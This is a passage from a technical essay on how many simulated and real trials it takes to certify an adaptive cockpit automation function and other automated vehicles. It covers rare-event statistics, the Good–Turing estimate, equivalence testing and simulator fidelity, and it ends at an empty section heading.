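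Costello then fitted an equation in which each of the six errors adds to the distance in proportion to its size. The equation accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation. In 25 further runs with randomly chosen settings, its predictions were off by an average of 6 per cent at 20 miles and 9 per cent at 10 miles, with a worst case of 30 per cent. Four experienced naval officers helped him set the tolerable error at 800 metres at 20 miles and 400 metres at 10 miles. He set his limits for the predicted error about 10 per cent lower, to allow for mistakes in the equation.

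This is a sensible way to answer Costello's question of how tracking gets worse as sensors degrade. The 729 runs were enough because the equation has only seven numbers to estimate, and every run helps to estimate all of them. But this relies on the assumption that each error has a linear effect on tracking, regardless of the other errors.

The same 729 runs would give almost no evidence that the failure rate in each combination is low, because one clean trial rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Running each combination again would not have helped, because the simulation repeated the same random errors to make the results reproducible. The evidence for the 10 per cent allowance is also weak. The true error never exceeded the prediction by more than 10 per cent in the 25 extra runs, but 25 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 11 per cent.

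### Covering pairs and triples

Testers who cannot run every combination often cover every pair of settings instead, such as strong wind with heavy traffic. Six variables with three levels each have 135 such pairs. A single run covers 15 of them, one for each pair of variables, so at least nine runs are needed, and in practice it takes about a dozen. Covering every triple takes a few dozen. The number of runs grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of variables, so combinatorial coverage avoids most of the growth in the table above.

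A dozen runs leave 717 of the 729 combinations untried and include at most 240 of the 540 triples of settings. If the pilot misses the tone only when she is tired while the radio is busy and the wind is strong, the testers may never see the failure. They will also miss most failures that happen only some of the time. If a pair of settings causes one unnoticed hand-back in a hundred flights, the problem will almost certainly not show up in a run or two. Because the testers pick runs for their variety, the share of runs that fail does not estimate how often the function would fail in service.

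Covering triples is a good way to find out which variables matter. He and Davies (2013), in *Validating an Air Traffic Management Concept of Operation using Statistical Modeling*, used it on a NASA program that predicts when two aircraft near an airport will come too close to each other. They varied 14 of its settings. Ten were numbers, such as the minimum separation, and each took five values, ranging up to 25 per cent either way. The other four were choices between two or three algorithms. Testing every combination would have taken about 352 million runs, but covering every triple took only 2,467.

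Only three of the 14 settings had much effect on how many losses of separation the program detected: the minimum horizontal separation, the time between checks, and the choice of conflict-detection algorithm. If that were true in general, the testers could replace 352 million combinations with 75. This is probably the best reply to the concern that a simulation has too many variables to test, since its results can depend on only a few of them.

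The evidence for it here is thin, however. Every run used the same encounter between the same two descending aircraft, and He and Davies acknowledge that varying the flight paths might have given a different result. Their measure of importance comes from fitting straight lines, so a setting that does harm at both ends of its range but none in the middle could score close to zero.

Their other experiment shows that a coarse grid can miss a small region where the result changes. They added a constant error of up to 1,000 feet in either direction to each aircraft's recorded altitude and looked at the predicted time until loss of separation. That time stayed the same nearly everywhere, except in a patch about 125 feet by 125 feet in the middle of a smooth region. The patch takes up about 1/256 of the area they tested. A grid with five values for each aircraft, spaced 500 feet apart, would have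 missed it. He and Davies used a statistical model to choose further runs around the patch, which revealed its triangular shape.

The patch covers a sixteenth of the range of each of two variables. With six variables, a patch of the same relative width would fill about one part in 17 million of the space, which would make it very hard to find. If errors of every size are equally likely, the patch hardly affects the overall failure rate, adding at most one failure in 17 million trials. But an altimeter with a constant error of the wrong size could keep an aircraft in the patch on every flight.

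Complexity also makes it harder for programs to search for such places. According to *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), which proposes a new way of generating dangerous traffic, existing search methods often scale poorly when many road users each follow their own path, and many rely instead on a few hand-picked variables. Methods for estimating the probability of rare events commonly assume simplified models, which can make the simulation less realistic.

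### Rare conditions that coincide

Some failures need several unusual things to happen together. Suppose an unnoticed hand-back requires a faulty heart-rate sensor, an emergency call on the radio and a sudden gust, each of which occurs on one flight in a hundred. If they are independent, all three occur together on one flight in a million. Testers need three million random flights to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the combination at least once. To show that the function fails in fewer than one in a thousand such cases, they need 3,000 cases, which would take about three billion random flights.

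They would do better to start every trial with all three conditions present, as White did with his dangerous circumstances, because 3,000 trials are then enough. But someone first has to think of that combination, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of conditions. Ten rare conditions form 120 groups of three, and a hundred form 161,700.

Adding conditions also makes unusual combinations more common. With ten independent conditions that each occur on one flight in a hundred, about one flight in 9,000 has three or more of them at once. With a hundred such conditions, about one flight in 13 does. Any particular group of three is still present on only one flight in a million, so a large share of flights now involve a combination that the testers have probably never tried. An overall failure rate accounts for these combinations as long as the simulation includes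 all hundred conditions, but a list of test scenarios written by hand does not.

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorts recorded test drives into classes by their features and predicts the same difficulty on the road. Good coverage of classes that combine several rare events should take an increasingly large number of scenarios. If thunderstorms tend to bring the gust, the emergency call and the sensor fault together, the combination occurs more often than one time in a million, so it is easier to find and more dangerous.

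### Behaviours that nobody has listed

The trial counts so far apply to a failure that the certifier could name in advance. She would also like to know that the function won't do something nobody has thought of. In a more complex environment, the function usually has more possible behaviours.

Suppose there are K rare behaviours, each with probability q per trial, and the testers want to see every one of them at least once. After n trials, a given behaviour is still missing with probability of about e^(−nq). For a 95 per cent chance that none is missing, it is enough that

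n = ln(K/0.05)/q

This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, about how many packets someone must buy to complete a set. If q stays at one in 10,000, going from 100 behaviours to 1,000 raises the number of trials only from 76,000 to 99,000. But if the behaviours share a fixed total probability, each becomes rarer as the list grows. With a total of 1 per cent, 100 behaviours still need 76,000 trials, but 1,000 need about 990,000.

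Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, did this calculation with drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They had a neural network sort three-second scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then added an imaginary, unseen category and calculated how many scenes would be needed for a 95 per cent probability of observing every category at least once.

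| Frequency of the unseen category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

In the top row, doubling the number of categories from 64 to 128 makes the requirement nearly eight times larger, while in the bottom row the number of categories makes no difference. Both results follow from applying the rule of three to the rarest category. In the bottom row, that is the unseen category, which has a frequency of one in 100,000, and three divided by that frequency is 300,000. In the top row, sorting the scenes into 128 categories creates some known categories that are rarer than the unseen one. The training data held 9,841 scenes, so a category with a single scene would need about 29,500 trials, close to the 29,986 that Roßberg and colleagues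 report for 128 categories.

They call their figures approximate because they ran far fewer repetitions than their own accuracy target required. They also balanced the data so that lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and staying in lane were about equally common. The frequencies of the categories therefore differ from those on a real motorway. The basic pattern should hold despite both problems, since it depends only on how rare the rarest category is.

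*SCOUT* (2025) defines scenario coverage as the degree to which a data set includes all the conditions, behaviours and hazards that a system may meet where it is designed to operate. It presents a tool for measuring this coverage in driving data, because exposing a system to every unsafe event is usually impractical. But seeing every category once is a modest achievement, because broad categories make coverage easy to inflate. Testers who want a good score have a reason to choose them. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that with only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, full coverage takes almost no effort.

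### Estimating what has not been seen

During codebreaking work in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in a sample, without a list of what could appear. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this total the missing probability mass. Turing and Good estimated it by dividing the number of things that had appeared exactly once by the size of the sample.

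A behaviour with probability q is absent from n trials with probability (1 − q)^n, so it adds q(1 − q)^n to the expected missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability nq(1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing this by n gives q(1 − q)^(n−1), which is almost the same as q(1 − q)^n when q is small. Summed over all behaviours, the expected number seen exactly once, divided by n, is therefore almost exactly the expected missing mass. This lets us estimate the missing mass without knowing how many behaviours there are or how common each one is.

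Suppose that in a million simulated flights the altitude function shows 40 kinds of odd behaviour, five of them only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next flight will show a new kind is then five in a million. Some new kinds will be harmless, so the chance of a new and dangerous one is lower, but a certifier whose limit is one in a million still has reason to ask for more flights.

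*STADS* (2018) applies the method to software testing. In its main example, a program called a fuzzer fed randomly altered files to an image decoder and recorded which path each file took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million files, no file had caused a crash, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next file would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was below one in a million. A first crash would count as something new, so the chance that the next file causes one should be no higher than this estimate.

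Estimating how many kinds remain is much harder than estimating their total probability. In the same example, the estimated share of all paths that the fuzzer had found implied a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392. The first total was too high and the second too low, even though the run was ordinary and the decoder was not especially large.

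The method assumes that testers draw their trials at random from a fixed mix. A fuzzer does not do this, because it chooses new files partly based on earlier results, and *STADS* treats this as a source of bias. The estimate also covers only files that the fuzzer can produce. Similarly, an estimate for the altitude function would leave out every behaviour that the simulation cannot generate.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee a small relative error in estimating the missing mass, the total probability of all unseen events, however large the sample. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), existing results apply only to this total and not to any single unseen event. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero when no event has appeared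 exactly once, but a certifier should not conclude from this that unseen events have zero probability.

How quickly the missing mass shrinks depends on how common each kind of situation is. If there are a hundred equally common kinds, testers will almost certainly have met them all after a thousand flights. Progress is much slower if the list has a heavy tail, meaning an endless series of rarer and rarer kinds that together still matter. For example, the second most common kind might occur a quarter as often as the most common, the third a ninth as often, and so on. After 10,000 flights, about one flight in 145 would still meet a new kind of situation, and after a million, about one in 1,450 would. In this example, reducing the chance of meeting a new kind by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many flights, and reducing it to one in a million would take about 480 billion flights.

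Nobody knows the full list of situations that can arise in flying or driving, but experience so far does not suggest that it is short. A review of rare driving situations, *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), found that even data sets built around rare and extreme events do not cover the full range of such events.

### Long runs with few independent moments

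Some behaviours take hours to develop, for instance because the pilot gets tired or delays build up at an airport. Testers may then run one long simulation and treat each moment in it as a trial. But neighbouring moments are alike, so if the pilot's workload is high at one moment, it will probably still be high a second later.

If each value has a correlation of r with the one before it, and earlier values have no further influence, then for estimating an average, n values are worth about

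n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones. A ten-hour flight has 36,000 seconds. With r = 0.99, these are worth about 181 independent observations, and with r = 0.999 only 18.

The effects of an event tend to last longer in a more complex environment. A gust stops affecting a lone aircraft within seconds or minutes, but in a simulated airspace with fifty aircraft, a runway closure at nine in the morning may still affect the spacing at noon. Encounters on the same simulated day also share weather and delays, so their failures can be correlated. Suppose there are 1,000 encounters a day, and failures on the same day have a correlation of just 0.01. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. Three million encounters then provide as much information as roughly 273,000 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a limit of about one failure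 in 91,000 encounters instead of one in a million.

Testers can avoid the problem by running many simulations from independent starting points and counting each as one trial, but every run must then include the hours before the moment of interest. The runs are even longer for the version of the altitude function that learns from each pilot, because its history goes back days or weeks.

### The cost of each trial

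More detail also makes each trial slower. At every step, a program that checks every pair of aircraft for a possible collision has one pair to check with two aircraft and 1,225 with fifty. Steimle and colleagues compare a simple and a more complex model of how a car moves, which differ in accuracy and computing time. Either might be good enough, depending on the test. They recommend against using more detail than the purpose requires. Each added model must also be checked against reality, which takes time in addition to the computing time.

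If each simulated flight takes one minute to run, three million flights would keep one computer busy for almost six years, though a thousand computers could finish in about two days. In *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*, He, Lee and Davies (2012) say that standard methods need so many runs that they become impractical even when a single run takes minutes or seconds. They suggest replacing the simulation with an emulator, a statistical model that is fitted to a limited number of runs, predicts the results of others, and estimates how uncertain those predictions are. This works best where small changes in the inputs cause small changes in the results.

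The emulator was tested on an early prototype of an adaptive flight controller, which uses neural networks to stabilise a damaged aircraft. The data came from 967 simulated runs of up to 20 seconds. The emulator was trained on 867 of these, then predicted whether the controller would fail in each of the other 100. It was right 89 times and missed only 3 of the 62 failures.

However, the controller failed in 569 of the 967 runs, so failure was common. When He and colleagues divided the failures into three classes by how long the aircraft stayed under control, the smallest class made up about 7 per cent of all runs. The emulator got all five test cases from that class wrong. The researchers attribute this to the small number of training examples and expect more runs to help, which seems likely. But if a behaviour occurs only once in a million runs, an emulator would have no examples to learn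 from unless the testers already knew where to look for it.

Faster computers and emulators do not speed up trials with real people, and a more complex scenario may need more people in each one. With two pilots and an air traffic controller in every trial, three million ten-minute flights would take 1.5 million person-hours, which is more than 900 years of full-time work for one person.

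## What does it take to validate the simulation, and why does fidelity add to the work?

The trial counts so far assume that the altitude function fails as often in simulation as it does in the air. Engineers test that assumption in steps. They check the concept, the code and the numerical solution, compare each component model with data, and then compare the assembled simulation with the real system. They then work out how uncertain the results are and state the conditions under which the simulation is valid. Official credibility rules include versions of these steps.

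Roungas, Meijer and Verbraeck (2018), in *A Framework for Optimizing Simulation Model Validation & Verification*, adopt a list of more than 70 validation and verification methods, and point out that limits on time and budget make it impossible to apply them all in one study. Real data, however, is usually in short supply, and some steps need far more of it than others.

### Concept, code and numerical solution

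Checking the concept means asking whether the model contains the right things. For example, pilots might read the description of the simulated pilot and object that it leaves out talking to air traffic control. Roungas and colleagues call this kind of check face validation. People who know the system judge whether the model and its results are reasonable. This takes expert time but no measurements, and it can catch large omissions. It works much less well for a failure that happens once in a million flights, because few experts will have seen one.

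Engineers check the code against the specification and test cases with known answers, such as Petty's falling object. The numerical solution needs its own check because most simulations advance in small time steps, which only approximate their equations. Petty's formula puts the object at 400 feet after ten seconds. A program that updates the object's position every tenth of a second, using its speed at the start of each step, gives 416 feet. With steps half as long, it gives 408 feet. Since halving the step seems to halve the error, an engineer can infer the correct answer without knowing the formula.

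This check needs computing time instead of real data. Added detail slows the check, because fast processes such as wheel vibration need shorter time steps.

### Runs that do not repeat

Two runs with the same inputs and the same random seed (the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws) should give the same result, but in many simulators they do not. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that five runs of one test with the same seed in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, produced two driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, when the physics engine gave different results.

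Estimates of how often simulated tests give inconsistent results vary. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA might do so. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a share of 1 to 5 per cent, depending on what counts as a failure. The researchers discarded those tests, but a certifier should keep them, because a test that fails only sometimes may lie at the edge of what the system can handle.

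*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several causes, including the physics engine, event scheduling, communication delays and floating-point arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps four digits gets 1,000 if it adds 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, but 1,001 if it adds the two small numbers first. Processors that share a calculation may add the numbers in a different order each time.

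*GPUSimBench* (2026) found three patterns of variation in simulators that run many copies of a scene in parallel on graphics processors, even with fixed seeds and all deliberate randomness switched off. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, the copies drifted apart within a run, but repeating the whole run gave the same distribution of results. In the other simulators, results either varied both between copies and between runs, or matched across copies and varied only between runs.

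The usual remedy is to treat each run as one random sample and widen the error bars accordingly, as *Beyond Infraction Scores* does. This accounts for the noise, but the noise may not resemble anything in the real world. If rounding determines how a simulated collision ends, part of the simulated failure rate comes from the rounding.

### Measuring the components

Engineers next compare each component model with laboratory or field data. For the altitude function, they would need recordings from the real heart-rate sensor, flight-test data for the aircraft, samples of radio traffic, and measurements of how often pilots miss tones.

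Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues describe how to validate simulations for a French project on automated driving in *Methodology, Procedures and Protocols for Evaluation of Applications and Virtual Test Facilities*. The report has separate procedures for sensors, vehicle dynamics, communications, traffic and bad weather, and the sensor procedures alone take up nearly 60 pages. To check a simulated camera, engineers photograph a chart of dots, a noise target and a colour chart with the real camera, then do the same in simulation. The radar procedure requires an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs echoes.

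Validating even one kind of simulated weather can require more than one comparison with real conditions. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers should compare simulated rain with real rain and also check that both affect the car's perception in the same way, because setting the right rainfall intensity is not enough to make the simulated rain credible.

Every added detail brings parameters that someone has to measure. For example, airborne collision avoidance systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The international standard for evaluating these systems uses a simple pilot model, which reacts to an advisory after a fixed delay of 5 seconds, or 2.5 seconds for later advisories. In *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems*, Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2020) built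 a more realistic model. Its 13 response probabilities vary with circumstances such as altitude and whether the advisory reverses the aircraft's vertical direction. The delay has a mean and a standard deviation for each of three types of advisory, which adds six more parameters.

Measuring a probability near one half to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 384 observations. Measuring thirteen such probabilities takes about 5,000 real advisories if each set of circumstances occurs equally often. If one set occurs in only 1 per cent of advisories, collecting 384 cases of it takes about 38,000 advisories.

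Existing figures for how often pilots respond to advisories differ widely. Stroeve and colleagues cite an analysis of recorded advisories in which pilots responded only 56 per cent of the time, whereas the lowest rate in their own simulations is 80 per cent. If two pilots decide independently, the chance that both ignore their first advisory is 4 per cent at the 80 per cent response rate and 19 per cent at the 56 per cent rate. Official figures for altimeter error also differ. The errors assumed in the international standard are larger than those in the equipment standards and follow a different distribution.

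### When detail makes the answer worse

Suppose the simple pilot model for the altitude function leaves out fatigue, noise, experience and time of day, and its predicted rate of missed tones is therefore wrong by 2 percentage points. Engineers add all four effects. Each needs a parameter, and uncertainty in that parameter adds a typical error of 1.5 points. Four independent errors combine to 1.5 × √4 = 3 points, so the more detailed model is less accurate. Measuring each parameter three times as precisely would reduce the combined error to 1 point, but would take nine times as much data per parameter.

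Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, compared the effects of missing detail and wrong parameters in simulations of a driverless race car. They had recorded the car lapping Monza at up to 267 km/h, and they ran the same driving software in simulation. Their full model of the car had 35 state variables. They also made simplified versions and two fully detailed ones, one with 10 per cent less tyre grip and the other with 10 per cent less downforce. They simulated the lap 30 times with each version.

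Some simplifications made the model much less accurate. A model that merged the left and right wheels got the car's largest sideways error wrong by more than 40 per cent, while the full model was within about 0.1 metres. Leaving out the shift of weight between the tyres doubled the mismatch in the largest error, but the resulting model matched the real car about 9 per cent better than the full model on a measure that covers the whole lap.

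Close to the limit of grip, the 10 per cent error in grip changed the simulated car's behaviour over 18 times as much as any of the simplifications did. There were no real laps at those speeds, so this figure compares each version with the full model, not with the real car. Sagmeister and colleagues conclude that correct parameters matter more than modelling every effect in full detail. That seems right for this car, as long as the model is not as crude as the one with merged wheels.

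### Assembling the models

Component models that pass their own tests can still produce wrong results when combined. For example, a heart-rate sensor model may be accurate for people sitting still, and a turbulence model may also be accurate. But if turbulence shakes the sensor loose in a real cockpit, the combined simulation is wrong unless it includes that interaction.

A simulation with n component models has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, so six models form 15 pairs and twelve form 66. Each aircraft in Stroeve and colleagues' simulation has about 16 models, counting the sensors, data links, parts of the pilot, flight controls and avoidance logic separately. These form 120 pairs and 560 groups of three. In most pairs, the two models probably don't affect each other, but someone has to justify that claim for each pair.

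Most published studies of the differences between simulated and real driving address one aspect at a time. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 such studies and counted 171 that addressed a single aspect, such as perception or traffic behaviour, 42 that addressed a combination, and 22 that addressed the system as a whole. Only 61 reported more than one family of measurements, such as sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. The review covers peer-reviewed work since 2018, so companies may do more than these counts show.

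Testing the assembled simulation requires recordings of the real system in operation and enough information about the conditions to reproduce them. Replacing simulated parts with real ones step by step can also help. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes hundreds of tests with the same road layouts and obstacles in four set-ups: full simulation, a real vehicle in a virtual environment, mixed reality, and fully real driving. If the results change when real cameras replace simulated ones, the simulated cameras are the first thing to check.

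The recordings used to check a simulation should not be the ones used to tune it. Suppose engineers adjust a simulated pilot until she misses 5 per cent of tones, as real pilots do, and she misses them only while talking. She might talk half the time and miss 10 per cent of the tones she hears then, or talk a quarter of the time and miss 20 per cent. Both versions match the data, but in busier airspace where she talks all the time, one predicts that she will miss 10 per cent and the other 20. More parameters allow more of these accidental matches, so the parts of a simulation need their own tests even when the whole gives a good result. Sagmeister and colleagues could not get exact tyre and suspension data for their car and fitted these values to recorded driving, so the close match at Monza is partly a result of the fitting.

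### "No significant difference"

Engineers often make the mistake of accepting a simulation because a test found no statistically significant difference between it and reality. With too little data, the test can miss a difference that exists.

Suppose the simulated pilot misses 5 per cent of tones. Testers play 20 tones to real pilots, who miss two. If the real rate were also 5 per cent, two or more misses would occur 26 per cent of the time, so the difference is not significant. But the same result is compatible with any real rate from about 1 to 32 per cent. If real pilots missed tones twice as often as the simulated one, a test of this size would detect the difference only 13 per cent of the time. Smaller samples make such differences harder to detect, so a manufacturer is more likely to pass this kind of test by collecting less data.

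An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The certifier first chooses a tolerance, for example a factor of two either way, which here means a real rate between 2.5 and 10 per cent. The test then assumes that the real rate lies outside this range unless the data rule that out. The testers calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the real rate and accept the simulation only if the whole interval lies inside the range. This amounts to two tests, one for each end of the range, each with a 5 per cent risk of error.

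Too little data now leads to rejection instead of acceptance, so passing takes much more data. If the simulation is exactly right, testers need about 400 tones, about 20 of them missed, for an 80 per cent chance of passing.

Equivalence tests also help when there is a lot of data. With 100,000 tones, the difference between 5.0 and 5.2 per cent is statistically significant, so an ordinary test would reject a simulation that is good enough for almost any purpose, while an equivalence test would accept it.

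Neither kind of test is much use with only one real observation. Sagmeister and colleagues had 30 simulated laps for each model but only one real lap. That is too few to tell whether a mismatch of 0.1 metres is large, because another real lap might have differed from the first by more.

### Eight real events

For rare failures, the amount of real data becomes the main obstacle. Suppose a failure occurs k times in N real flights, so the estimated rate is k/N. The logarithm of that estimate has a standard error of about 1/√k. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from the estimate divided by e^(1.96/√k) to the estimate multiplied by it. For the simulated rate to be within a factor of two of the real one, that factor can be at most 2:

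k = (1.96/ln 2)² ≈ 8

If the failure happens once in 10 million flights, it takes about 80 million flights to observe eight failures, or eight years of traffic at White's figure of 10 million flights a year. The altitude function, with a limit of one in a million, would need about 8 million.

Eight events are the minimum, and they are enough only if the observed rate happens to equal the simulated one. Even then, an exact calculation gives a slightly wider interval. An equivalence test with an 80 per cent chance of passing needs about 20 events, or 200 million flights. A stricter tolerance of 20 per cent, using the formula that gives eight, needs about 116 events and more than a billion flights.

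Eight failures in 80 million real flights would be enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the real rate is below 1.8 in 10 million, so anyone with that record would hardly need the simulation. New automation has no such record, which is why its developers simulate it. They can instead compare simulated and real values of more common quantities, such as missed tones or the distance between aircraft, and rely on the model to estimate the rate of the rare failure from those.

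### Average miss distance and near-collisions

Stroeve and colleagues at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, Delft University of Technology and elsewhere show how unreliable that step can be. They simulated two encounters between aircraft with TCAS II, the current collision avoidance system, and with ACAS Xa, its intended successor. They first ran each encounter once with perfect sensors and standard pilots. Then they added sensor errors, variation in how quickly and strongly pilots respond, and finally pilots who respond to only 80 per cent of advisories. They ran each of these settings 10,000 times.

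In the more dangerous encounter, the aircraft fly at the same height and would collide if nobody acted. The table gives the vertical distance between them at the closest point. A near-collision means they come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same time.

| Simulated variation | TCAS II: average (feet) | TCAS II: lowest 0.5% below (feet) | TCAS II: near-collisions | ACAS Xa: average (feet) | ACAS Xa: lowest 0.5% below (feet) | ACAS Xa: near-collisions |
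|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 900 | – | 0 | 1,200 | – | 0 |
| Sensor errors | 783 | 525 | 0 | 1,061 | 725 | 0 |
| Sensor errors and varying pilot reactions | 867 | 555 | 0 | 1,146 | 796 | 0 |
| The same, with 80% response | 963 | 0 | 0.58% | 1,054 | 0 | 1.14% |

For TCAS II, the average distance is largest in the bottom row, which is also the only row with near-collisions. An engineer who looked only at averages would think the last change had made the encounter safer. ACAS Xa has a larger average than TCAS II in every row, yet it has about twice as many near-collisions in the bottom row.

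The simulation without variation also misrepresented how TCAS II behaves. In that simulation, TCAS II always told the first aircraft to descend and the second to climb. With sensor errors, it told each aircraft to climb about half the time and to descend the other half, because small altimeter errors determined which aircraft seemed higher.

All the near-collisions come from one encounter, and Stroeve and colleagues say their results are not meant to support general conclusions about which system is better. They compare simulations with each other, so the bottom row is not necessarily the most accurate. Finding no near-collisions in 10,000 runs rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. Their simulated pilot is always immediately and correctly aware of the advisory, even if he then ignores it, so the model would need another component to represent a pilot who misses a tone.

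Still, the study strongly supports including some kinds of detail. Every near-collision in the table happened because a pilot did not respond, so a simulation that left out non-response would have missed them all, however closely its sensors matched real ones. For the same reason, I expect the simulated pilot to need most of the effort in validating the altitude function.

### Comparing one simulator with another

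Because real data are scarce, some researchers check simulators against each other. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used three simulators and three lane-keeping systems, which steer a car from camera images. A search program generated roads in one simulator to find those on which the car left its lane. The team then ran a sample of the failing roads five times in each of the other two simulators, and counted a failure as confirmed only if the car failed every time. On average, this confirmed 47 per cent of the failures.

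The figure comes from a search for difficult roads, so it does not show that simulators disagree about half of all roads. The search also counted a failure as unconfirmed if even one of ten repeats succeeded. On 16 test roads that the team had designed beforehand, all three systems stayed in their lane in every simulator. A trained classifier predicted disagreements mostly on roads that fell between clear passes and clear failures.

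When the search used two simulators at once and the third confirmed the results, the share of confirmed failures rose to 70 per cent. Part of this rise may be because only one simulator had to confirm each failure instead of two. One pair of simulators reached 99 per cent for one of the systems, but the confirming simulator was Udacity, where the car could not steer as sharply. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the weaker steering could explain why Udacity seemed more reliable for confirming failures than for finding them, since it added spurious ones during the search.

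Disagreement between simulators shows, without any real data, that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because two of these three simulators use the same game engine and all three could leave out the same thing. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false alarms (simulated failures that do not happen in reality) from false confidence (real failures that the simulation misses). Confirming failures in a second simulator reduces false alarms. A certifier worries more about false confidence, but this study did not look for roads where every simulated car passes and a real one would fail.

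### Uncertainty in the inputs

So far the simulation has used one value for each parameter. To find out how much uncertainty in those values affects the failure rate, engineers draw a new value for each parameter from its plausible range, run all the flights, and then repeat this with another set of values. This gives a range of failure rates instead of a single one. With 100 sets and three million flights per set, the altitude function needs 300 million simulated flights.

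This step requires a measured spread for every parameter and information about which parameters vary together. With twenty parameters, 190 pairs could be correlated. If pilots who react slowly also tend to miss more tones, for example, drawing the two values independently would make the worst pilots too rare in the simulation.

A sensitivity analysis can reduce the work. Engineers vary the parameters to see which ones change the failure rate, then focus on measuring those. If three parameters out of twenty account for nearly all the uncertainty, rough values are enough for the rest. But engineers have to test sensitivity for the rare failure itself, since a parameter can have little effect on the average and a large one on the tail. Stroeve and colleagues say that a systematic sensitivity analysis of their pilot parameters remains to be done.

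The resulting range covers only uncertainty about what is in the model. If nobody has modelled the loose heart-rate sensor, no choice of parameters will include its effect.

### Stating the domain of validity

Finally, engineers use the records of all the earlier comparisons to list the conditions in which the simulation has passed. The list often covers fewer conditions than the developers want.

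With each added variable, real tests cover a smaller share of the conditions that the simulation can represent. If they cover 80 per cent of the range of every variable, they cover at most 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, of the combinations of six variables. With twelve variables, the share falls to 7 per cent. Strong wind and heavy traffic may each be within their tested ranges even though nobody has compared the simulation with reality when both occur together.

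Testing every combination in reality is even less practical than in simulation. For the 729 combinations in the earlier example, 400 tones in each would require playing about 292,000 tones to real pilots. Engineers therefore test some combinations and assume that the simulation is about equally accurate for those in between. This is reasonable where behaviour changes smoothly, but He and Davies's small triangular patch shows that it doesn't always.

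A simpler simulation may be the better choice for a limited domain. In work by Sagmeister and colleagues, most of the simplified models came closer to the full model as the car drove less aggressively. If the domain excludes driving near the limit of grip, engineers could use one of these simplified models and measure fewer parameters.

The domain also changes when the system changes. If the manufacturer of the altitude function fits a new heart-rate sensor, engineers have to measure it and repeat any whole-system comparison that depended on the old one. In a simulation with 16 component models, they also have to reconsider the 15 pairs of models that include the sensor.

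## What does adaptation add, and how can it be contained?

A new heart-rate sensor changes the altitude function once, on a known date, but the version that learns each pilot's normal heart rate changes after every flight. If engineers finish three million simulated flights in April, the function in the cockpit may differ by June from the one they tested.

### The same input after different histories

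Suppose the learning version keeps its threshold 20 points above the pilot's usual workload estimate, u. After each flight, it moves u a tenth of the way towards that flight's average, x:

u(new) = 0.9u + 0.1x

It starts with u = 50, which gives the original threshold of 70. A pilot then makes ten busy flights with an average estimate of 65, followed by ten quiet ones with an average of 40. This leaves her threshold at about 67. If the same quiet flights had come first, it would be about 77. When her estimate reaches 72 on the next flight, the function takes over altitude only if the quiet flights came last.

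This function is still fairly easy to test because the threshold captures everything that matters about its history, so testers can set the threshold directly instead of replaying twenty flights. That shortcut isn't available for a neural network that adjusts thousands of numbers. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the exact state of an adaptive system as unobservable and therefore unknown.

Learning can go wrong even in smooth flight. An adaptive flight controller adjusts its settings to reduce the error between the aircraft's actual and desired response. When it does this well, the error is close to zero and gives the controller little to learn from. Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that the algorithm may then fit its settings to measurement noise. Engineers can add a small disturbance to keep the learning accurate, though this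 makes control less steady, or they can switch learning off when the error is small.

*Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, a set of NASA slides (Nguyen, 2018), describes a related problem called parameter drift. A bounded disturbance can make a learned parameter grow without limit even while the control commands look normal, so testers who watch only the commands would miss the drift.

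### Switching near the threshold

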